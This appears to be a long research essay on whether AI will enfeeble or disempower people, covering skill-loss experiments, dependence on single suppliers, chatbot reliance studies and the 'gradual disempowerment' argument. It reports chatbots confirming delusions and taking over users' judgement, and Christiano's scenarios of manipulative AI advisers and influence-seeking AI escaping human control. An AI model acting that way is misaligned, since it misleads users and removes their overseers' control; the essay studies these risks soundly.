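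People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap more likely comes from missed practice, or from participants putting in less effort once the help was gone, particularly as their pay did not depend on their answers. If they did put in less effort, this is a small and brief example of the loss of will that worries writers on enfeeblement. But the overall difference in skipping between the AI group and the others was small enough to be due to chance.

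### When AI help improves learning

Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. They spent about as long on the task as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most AI users asked for explanations. The 9 percent who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later.

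Contractor and Reyes tested what students learn from AI in a fixed amount of time. This matters because the Chinese pupils could finish early, and most seem to have done so.

People can even learn more with less effort. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear writing and had some of them practise on a cover letter, with or without an AI tool that rewrote it. The AI group typed much less and reported less effort than the group that practised without the tool, but wrote better letters when tested without AI, straight away and the next day. In another experiment, people who only read a letter the AI had improved learned as much as people who practised with the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example.

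In the model, practice fell, but the learning rate rose by more. This may not happen with harder skills. One good letter shows most of what there is to learn about the five principles that the tool applied and the graders were looking for, but one finished program shows much less about how to find the fault in another program.

On average, studies of programming courses show no clear effect of AI use on learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the ten let students use AI in the final exam, so those exams measured something other than what the students had learned. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023),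 an early experiment, found that beginners who had practised with a code generator did no worse than other beginners when tested without it a week later.

People who already know a field may benefit most from using AI. A trial by David Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. When all the lawyers then worked without it, those who had used it did better by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal, a newsletter on AI. Senior lawyers gained the most, while junior lawyers had more good results and more poor ones. The trial's registration mentions training in how to use the tool, so part of the gain may come from that training.

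A similar split appears among competitive programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for the leading student contests. The contests bar AI, which gives ambitious programmers a reason to keep practising and also screens out those who relied on AI instead of practising.

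### Which losses matter for overseeing AI

Some of these skills are safe to lose. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when a tool can supply it. A doctor's skill at spotting adenomas would also matter less if the software were always available and found everything the doctor missed, but the software in the Polish centres evidently did not meet that standard.

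People can check some work without being able to do it. Anyone who can multiply can check a long division, and a taxi passenger who can't read a map can still tell when the taxi has reached the station. A diagnosis or a legal argument has no such quick test. Checking one takes much of the knowledge needed to produce it, so people who lose the skill also lose the ability to check the work.

People often check AI's work badly even when they have the knowledge to do it well. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI was wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study in which people were more accurate with AI's help, but over several weeks became less accurate at judging new items without it. At the software company that set out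 to double its output, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Doctors can also fail to accept good advice. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74, although GPT-4 alone scored 92. When a machine is that much more accurate, a doctor who overrules it at random adds errors, so keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell which answers to reject.

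For that job, debugging, understanding the underlying concepts, and having the patience to work through problems with no quick answer matter more than speed or recall. Shen and Tamkin found the biggest gap in debugging, and Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI for answers gave up more easily. Both results show how people miss out on practice, but they come from sessions of about an hour or less, so they don't measure how much skill people lose over years.

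The delay could make the problem hard to spot, because the people now checking AI's work mostly learned their jobs before it arrived. In the invented example, the expert still has two thirds of her skill after ten years of halved practice, while the beginner who started alongside the machine has one third. A firm could get adequate checking for a decade and then lose it as its senior staff retired. Airlines counter this by regularly sending pilots back to the simulator to practise failures they may never meet in the air. Most other employers have little reason to pay for hours of practice that produce nothing they can sell.

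## Reliance on systems that few people could replace

Few skills have disappeared from ordinary life as completely as growing food. In 1820, 72 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and an acre of wheat took 50 to 60 hours of labour with a walking plough, sickle and flail, according to Historical Statistics of the United States. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service puts agriculture's share of the workforce at 41 percent in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000.

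Food did not run short as the American population grew from about 76 million to 281 million over the twentieth century, and the country still exported more food than it imported. Five million tractors had replaced 22 million work animals. Farms also became more specialised. According to USDA Economic Research Service tables, the average farm produced about five commodities in 1900 and little more than one by 2002, so a modern wheat farmer buys groceries like everyone else.

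Most Americans could not feed themselves if the shops closed, but it would be odd to call them enfeebled for that reason. Weakness is about what a person can do, and even very capable people rely on others to keep supplying what they need, as an Olympic rower relies on the water company.

### What makes reliance safe

Four conditions have kept reliance on farmers tolerable. Enough people still know how to farm, since the 1.9 percent of the workforce that farmed in 2000 was more than two million people, who could teach others. There are about 2.1 million farms, so one bankruptcy does not cause a shortage. Stored grain lasts from one harvest to the next, and imports can cover a bad year. A shopper who dislikes one company's flour can buy another's.

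Farming only partly meets these conditions, because all those farms buy fuel, fertiliser and seed from far fewer companies. Suppliers that look separate can share a weak point, and it is hard to tell how much this matters until something fails.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The association's panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, and power stations disconnected one after another. The final escalation took about 90 seconds, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

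Spain had many solar, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants, but they all fed one grid and failed together. Having several suppliers helps only if they can fail separately. The French grid kept running because automatic systems cut its connection to Spain in time. Ten minutes after the collapse, power from France restarted the first Spanish substation, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. Morocco's grid also helped.

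Restoring power also required know-how held in reserve. Engineers started hydroelectric plants that need no outside power, built small islands of supply around them, then joined the islands together. *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), from Spain's nuclear safety regulator, CSN, describes the work. Crews had to repeat many of the steps because their procedures assumed a local failure with the rest of the grid still running. Some plants that should have started by themselves did not. Still, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 percent of demand by seven the next morning.

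Fallbacks worked best where someone had prepared them. Nuclear plants ran their safety equipment on diesel generators for the 5 to 15 hours it took to get outside power back. One generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, and a spare took over. Barcelona's Vall d'Hebron hospital could run on its generators for about 40 hours, according to Catalan News' *Electric generators and outpatient visits cancelled* (2025). Air traffic control kept running, and pharmacists worked from handwritten prescriptions (Galvin, 2025: *Amid major outage, health workers in Spain and Portugal adapted*).

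Spain's ambulance services, however, had no plan for a blackout. Some still had older radios that could have replaced the failing mobile networks, but staff often did not know how to use them. Eight people reportedly died because of the power cut, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Spain's mortality monitoring system estimated 147 more deaths than expected over three days. That total could be due to chance, but the increase among people aged 65 to 84 probably was not.

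A household that had switched electricity companies the week before would still have lost power at the same moment that afternoon. Being able to switch protects people from slower problems, such as rising prices or worsening service.

The blackout was also a fairly mild test because it lasted only about ten hours in most places. The hospital would have run out of fuel in a two-week power cut.

The experts want automatic controls for some voltage-reducing equipment because operators had been switching it by hand, which was far too slow. That is awkward for anyone worried about enfeeblement, because this is the kind of handover that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. The grid remained safe to rely on partly because engineers could still restart it after the automatic systems had failed.

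### The same conditions applied to AI

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. People are also starting to hand over whole errands to AI. That month Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that phones insurers to negotiate prices, cancels unused subscriptions and looks for discounts, according to *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026) from 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within about six weeks, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They are now available to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

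AI has few suppliers compared with farming. The main companies offering personal agents to consumers include OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, and some of their products have a single point of failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that all of OpenAI's Dots ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, at launch. A fault in that model could affect every Dot at once, much as the voltage surge affected every power station on the grid. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and no company can switch off those copies. Such models are probably the best protection available, although running them still takes computers and expertise.

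A country can't store a year's legal advice or computer code the way it can store a year's grain, because each new problem needs a new answer. Companies can keep written procedures and staff who remember how to follow them. If a large AI supplier stopped, its competitors might not have enough computing power to take on all its customers at once.

The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI could replace the experts who would step in if it failed, including the programmers who maintain it. There are still many such experts, but their number could shrink as today's senior staff retire. Tractors still needed farmers, so a small share of the population went on farming and kept its knowledge current. Electricity had never replaced the jobs of the engineers who restarted Spain's grid.

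Switching AI agents takes more than changing a monthly subscription. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) describes how Muse and Dots can reach a user's email, logins and calendar. Someone who switches has to give a second company the same access and teach the new agent their habits. They also have to realise that they should switch, and bad advice is harder to notice than a power cut because it can seem like good advice.

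### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. They could not see what users truly valued or did afterwards, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could cause these things. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

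The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Pattern | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | the chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated moral judgement | the user trusts only the chatbot on right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
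| Attachment | the user's sense of identity depends on the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | the user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That figure is for conversations rather than people, and one very reliant person may account for dozens of them.

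About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 percent for software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later said they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do, and it told them, though it could have helped them work it out themselves.

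Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

Users' ratings were a poor warning of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Users who had adopted false beliefs had no reason to look for a different adviser, so being free to switch did not protect them.

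Companies train chatbots on human preferences, which could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and picked the best with a model of human preferences, of the kind used in training. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the others, so this kind of training may not create the problem, but it doesn't correct it.

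Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise also appeared within individual high-risk subjects, so a shift in which subjects people discussed can't explain all of it. It could still reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Relying on a chatbot for company

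People usually fall back on friends and family for emotional support. Sharma and colleagues judged that in about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support had collapsed. This finding doesn't show whether the chatbot had displaced other people or the user had turned to it because nobody else was left.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab provides some evidence on which came first. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The table shows differences in final scores, adjusted for starting scores. The last column gives the regression coefficient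 on daily time, which is positive when people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended with higher scores.

| Outcome and scale | Average at the start | Engaging voice compared with text | Coefficient on daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 | +0.03 (may be chance) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 1.45, after one week | −0.11 | +0.10 |
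| Problematic use, such as compulsive use (1–5) | 1.20, after one week | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The differences between voice and text were small and faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03 points) but less emotionally dependent (by 0.06).

Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the number of minutes, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. If chatbots did cause the difference, they would be weakening the social ties that people would need without them. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the season could also explain this because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

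Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and nearly three quarters had never used a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner. The trial therefore can't show much about people who choose an AI partner and talk to it for hours. Sharma and colleagues found some of these people in the Claude data. These users gave their partners names and anniversaries and kept files to preserve the relationship from one conversation to the next, so another company's chatbot would not be a replacement for them.

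## Whether institutions will still need people

People may lose leverage if companies and governments stop needing them. This is the opposite of people needing AI too much, as when someone can't get through the day without a chatbot. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that institutions could stop needing people.

### Influence that comes from being needed

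Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions serve people fairly well, although history shows that they don't have to. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need people to run. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has a reason to run schools, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than voting does, and is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

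| System | What it needs from people | How people steer it on purpose | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | work and spending | strikes, boycotts, choice of job | most jobs, and many decisions about what to buy and invest in |
| Culture | people to create, spread and adopt ideas | teaching, criticism, moderation | writing, music, news, advice and companionship |
| State | taxes, officials, soldiers and cooperation | votes, protests, lawsuits | administration, policing and much of the tax base |

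Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and most people get the money they spend by working. If AI does their work more cheaply, they will have less money to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what they want. This could happen without anyone planning it, because competition pushes companies to replace their staff, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, and countries that refuse to automate fall behind their rivals.

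People could still be comfortable. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. It then grows twentyfold, and households buy 140. They are twice as well off, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70 percent to 7, and the other 93 percent goes to other uses, such as building computers for AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the more extreme version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

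Their argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate companies, and newspapers expose corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let these systems correct one another can also spread the damage. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence public opinion and the law. Companies that grow rich by replacing people would be able to do the same and would have a stronger motive.

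Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer lack money, but the government no longer depends on their taxes and they depend on its payments. If the government instead protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what they read and watch, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power would protect them from the government but leave policy more exposed to manipulation.

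The idea goes back at least to 2019, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Christiano expected machine learning to be much better at pursuing easily measured goals than at pursuing what people really want. Police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, for example. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and believe they were using the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and contrasted it with a second scenario, in which AI systems that seek influence suddenly break away from human control.

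Christiano's slow scenario depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people in general could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because the owners would no longer need most people.

### Busy, skilled and unnecessary

People could lose their bargaining power without becoming lazy or incapable. A court interpreter might work 45 hours a week and improve every year, but if a machine can interpret just as well for a few pence an hour, the court has no reason to hire her, and she could not put pressure on it by going on strike. If she spent her free time learning another language, that would be good evidence against passivity, but it would not restore her bargaining power. Evidence that people use freed hours well therefore can't refute the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

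Skill loss could speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, which would make people easier to replace.

Americans aged 25 to 54 did as much work in total, paid and unpaid, in 2005 as in 1900, and their paid work, which matters more for leverage, rose slightly. Machines changed what employers needed people to do over that century, but employers still needed people. This is good evidence about machines that leave some of the work to people, such as tractors that need drivers. It doesn't test the scenario's central condition, that a machine can also do whatever work people would have moved into.

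Time diaries might not give much warning either, because they record how much people work but not how easily their employers could manage without them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. During the rise, people would be working and earning more than ever. Sharma and colleagues similarly expect people to compete first with other people who use AI, and only later with AI working alone.

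Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of large companies' decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become, since people can't influence rules they don't understand.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already need their citizens less than before. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by payments from abroad, usually for oil, and only a small part of the population works to earn them. A government funded by taxes on a few highly automated AI companies would be in a similar position. If governments stay responsive to citizens because they need them, rentier states should be less democratic than other countries.

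Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He estimated that oil lowered the democracy score of a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, did not have this effect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts, but taxes accounted for only about a sixth of oil's effect.

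Ross also mentions in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country with itself over time. His result therefore came mainly from differences between countries, which could have other causes, such as history or religion. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of later studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and reports that researchers with better data did find the effect by that method.

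From 1960 to 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, countries without oil were nearly three times as likely to do so as countries with it. Ross argues that oil made little difference to politics until it funded governments. In the 1970s, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to receive money that foreign companies had previously kept.

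The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and concluded that oil does not hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that this might have been true until the 1970s but has not been since about 1980.

If oil money frees a government from depending on its citizens, running out of oil should make it need them again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was also spreading elsewhere in some of these decades, but fifteen years after the peak, these countries scored about 9 points above the general trend among the oil producers on a 100-point democracy scale. Government revenue fell by about 10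 percent of national income over the first ten years, while protests for democracy and competition in elections increased. Governments seem to become more accountable when they lose oil revenue, as well as less accountable when they gain it, although these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the whole pattern comes from one region. Most oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic after the early 1980s, and so did Indonesia. In their account, oil has kept dictators in power mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and the smallest of these monarchies distort the statistics because they are the few small principalities that survived. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no general effect of oil, and they suggest it may even have helped some new democracies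 last.

Experiments on taxation give better evidence about causes, because chance decides who is taxed. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* covers a large Congolese city where the government began collecting property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent, and the share of residents who attended town meetings or submitted evaluations of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid, so being asked to pay may have been enough to make some of them demand a say. Ross's review describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a tax made people monitor officials more closely, but a windfall did not.

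### What oil can tell us about AI

The oil evidence suggests that governments listen less to citizens whose money they don't need, at least where citizens had little power to begin with. The evidence on established democracies is more encouraging. Norway, Canada and the United States all became major oil producers and stayed democratic, and studies disagree on whether oil strengthens or weakens existing democracies. Ross's 2001 estimates suggest that a new oil field harms democracy far more in a poor country than in a rich one.

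Even in democracies, money that doesn't come from voters seems to weaken voters' control over politicians. Ross's review covers seven studies of regions or towns within countries, including Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, windfalls kept elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 percent rise in federal transfers was associated with a 10 to 12 percentage point rise in the corruption that auditors found.

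The comparison with oil states may understate the risk in one way and overstate it in another. A government with oil revenue can do without taxes, but it still needs soldiers, clerks and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. AI might replace them too, so an automated state could depend on its citizens much less than any oil state has. But many of the countries that would adopt AI first have strong courts, parties and newspapers, which most oil dictatorships never had.

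Oil states also show that a population can have little influence and still be comfortable. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for taxes on AI use, compares a future of AI-driven unemployment with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most people in those countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent large parts of their oil income on jobs, subsidies and services for their citizens. Saudis are far richer than they would be without oil but can't vote their rulers out, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

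### The decline of clubs and meetings

People can also lose influence by taking less part in public life. *Bowling Alone* (2000), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, documented falling participation in the United States, partly with time diaries. Between 1965 and 1995, the average time Americans spent on clubs and other non-religious organisations fell from 3.7 to 2.3 hours a month, and the share who spent any time on a community organisation on an average day fell from 7 to 3 percent.

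Putnam attributed about a quarter of the wider decline in civic life to television and other electronic entertainment. He based this estimate on his finding that each extra hour of television a day went with about 10 percent less participation in most civic activities. Viewing had risen by about an hour a day, and many of these activities had declined by 35 to 40 percent. He gave more weight to generational change, as less active generations replaced people who had grown up before and during the Second World War. He attributed no more than a tenth of the decline to longer working hours, money worries and two-career families, and about the same to suburban sprawl.

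Putnam offered these shares as rough guesses. Heavy viewers may be people who would have stayed at home anyway, and the political scientist Pippa Norris found that people who watched television news were more active in politics than others. But television reduced voting in cities that happened to get it early, so at least some of its effect is probably real.

Civic life declined while employers and governments needed people as much as ever. Machines had therefore not made participation pointless, yet people still gave up some of their deliberate influence. This weakens the case that people will defend their influence once AI threatens it. If a shortage of time explained only a tenth of the decline, extra free time from AI probably wouldn't bring many people back to meetings.

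### Shares, taxes and votes

The simplest objection is that people don't need jobs to have power. They could own shares in AI companies, or vote for governments that tax them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal form similar to a company's, points out that people would keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI could do less harm than taxing workers, because a tax on pay can discourage people from working, whereas AI may not want leisure.

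Kulveit and colleagues support heavier taxes on AI, but expect the taxes to delay the problem more than solve it. Companies would have a large incentive to avoid them, and countries that didn't tax AI could grow faster than those that did. Votes also matter less if AI carries out decisions instead of people. Politicians might rely on AI to explain laws, draft new ones and put them into practice, even while elections went on as before. Similarly, British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

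Widely held shares would probably protect people better than benefits, since shareholders don't depend on the government's annual budget. But shares have value only if courts enforce ownership, and without jobs, people who lost their shares couldn't rebuild their savings by working, as they can today. Owning capital also may not keep people influential in a fast-changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to factory owners.

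### A few people or nobody

Another objection is that people will own and instruct the AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, the power most people lose would go to a small group of company directors and political leaders, and humanity as a whole would not lose control. On this view, the result would be a familiar kind of oligarchy, unless the AI systems had goals of their own.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in this way, but they think it could go further. A director who overruled faster and better-informed machines would lose money to one who didn't, so even the winners might end up approving decisions they couldn't follow. Monarchs who kept their crowns after losing their power are only a partial parallel, because much of that power was taken by force or given up under threat. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later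 kings gave way partly because they had seen what could happen. People at the top can usually see a threat to their own position, so I think control by a few is more likely than control by nobody, at least at first.

The difference might be hard for most people to notice in daily life, but it affects which policies would help. Antitrust law, limits on executive power and public ownership could all restrain a small group of people. They would do much less about competition that pushes every owner to delegate more.

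### An old trend, and resistance to it

People were losing leverage before AI. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, and about a tenth do today. Companies also lobbied successfully against the public interest long before chatbots existed. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his scenario would look much like this. If the trend is old, AI may deserve less blame, and ordinary political reforms may deserve more attention.

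Kulveit and colleagues reply that until now, even the worst governments have needed a population that could work and fight, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly governments can treat people, which would make the last part of the trend much more dangerous than the earlier part.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist this. He points out that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. Governments and inventors decide whether to use a technology as well as whether to build it, and voters can push back at either stage. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of powerful AI as well as from the technology itself, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers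 believe it and withdraw their money.

This is a serious gap in the argument, because a gradual process gives people time to react. But the oil states suggest that resistance works best against a government that is short of money. Protests for democracy grew after oil production peaked, when rulers had less to spend on keeping people content. A government rich from AI could afford to keep people content, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that it might also use automated surveillance to predict and prevent unrest. People therefore have the best chance of setting the terms while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

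### Whether a peaceful loss would be bad

If AI governed better than people do, some people would gladly let it. People already leave decisions to surgeons, pilots and central banks without feeling oppressed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that judging such a loss of influence means deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and measurement cannot settle these questions of value.

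Kulveit and colleagues accept that some outcomes might be pleasant. They compare such outcomes to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities have little influence over the countries they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while having little effect on where the world is heading. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls.

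The more practical worry is that people couldn't correct a mistake. A patient can change surgeons, and a parliament can rewrite a central bank's instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. Handing most decisions to AI would be much less risky for a society that could take them back, even if daily life looked the same either way.

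## What the record predicts at three levels of automation

Time records can support a rough projection of how people would spend their days in a heavily automated economy, but they can't show whether people would keep their influence. The projection starts from the 2025 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.03 hours a day, or 21.2 hours a week. People with jobs averaged about 35 hours a week.

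The projection takes three cases, in which AI removes 4 percent of those 21.2 hours, half of them, or nearly all of them. The arithmetic is simple:

freed hours = 21.2 × share of paid hours that AI removes

added leisure = freed hours × share of each freed hour that people spend on leisure

The same calculation works for screen time and home production. The difficulty is choosing the shares, which have to come from people who worked less for some other reason. The projection also rests on these assumptions:

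- People keep their incomes. Without this, the unemployed of Marienthal would be a better guide than anyone below.
- Leisure means the Bureau's category of leisure and sports, which averaged 36.1 hours a week in 2025.
- Screen time means television plus games and computer use for leisure, which together averaged 22.6 hours.
- Home production means housework, shopping and care of other people, which averaged 23.2 hours.
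- Time spent on education does not change.
- Commuting does not change either. Ending it, along with job search and other work-related activities, would free up to two more hours a week.

### What people do with an hour they don't work

The table makes several comparisons between people who work more and people who work less, using the 2025 survey. It divides the difference in time spent on each activity by the difference in working time, to show how many minutes of each hour not worked went to that activity. The first row instead uses the earlier research on the 2008 recession, with sleep taken out of leisure to match the Bureau's definition.

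| Comparison | Leisure | Screens | Home production |
|---|---|---|---|
| States where the recession cost more work, compared with other states | 16 | 7 (television only) | 23 |
| Part-time workers, compared with full-time workers | 18 | 11 | not published |
| Adults living with children: without jobs, compared with those with jobs | 16 | 8 (television only) | 30 |
| Adults not living with children: without jobs, compared with those with jobs | 32 | 23 (television only) | 14 |
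| People aged 65–74, compared with people aged 55–64 | 38 | 29 | 15 |

Between a quarter and nearly two thirds of each hour not worked goes to leisure. The share is lowest among people with something else to do, such as looking after children. The average for adults living with children combines very different figures for men and women. Women without jobs had only 12 more minutes of leisure for each hour they didn't work, while men had 34. The men's figure is rough because few men in this group had no job.

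These all compare different people. Someone may be out of work because they are ill, or work part-time because they are studying, and the illness or study could itself change how they spend the day. But the comparisons cover a much wider range of working hours than any experiment has.

### If AI saves 4 percent of working time

If every American worker saved as much time as the South Korean AI users whom Suh and Oh surveyed, the saving would be roughly 4 percent of 21.2 hours, or 51 minutes a week. At 1.4 percent, the average saving for all South Korean workers, it would be 18 minutes.

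Today's AI users are the closest comparison, and their experience suggests that little of the saved time would become time away from work. Danish chatbot users worked as many hours as similar non-users, which would mean no added leisure. The South Korean users took about a third of their saved time as slack at work. That would be 17 minutes a week, which a time-use diary would still record as work.

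The top of the range comes from supposing that employers sent everyone home 51 minutes early. When Japan and South Korea shortened the working week by law, people spent most of the freed time on leisure and personal care and did not do more housework. If four fifths of the 51 minutes went to leisure, which is a guess at what "most" means, people would gain about 41 minutes of leisure.

About three quarters of that time might go to screens, adding half an hour of screen time a week. Aguiar and colleagues' estimates for young men imply this share, excluding sleep, meals and washing, and the figures for people aged 65 to 74 imply nearly the same. If people instead followed the recession pattern, they would do up to 20 more minutes of home production a week.

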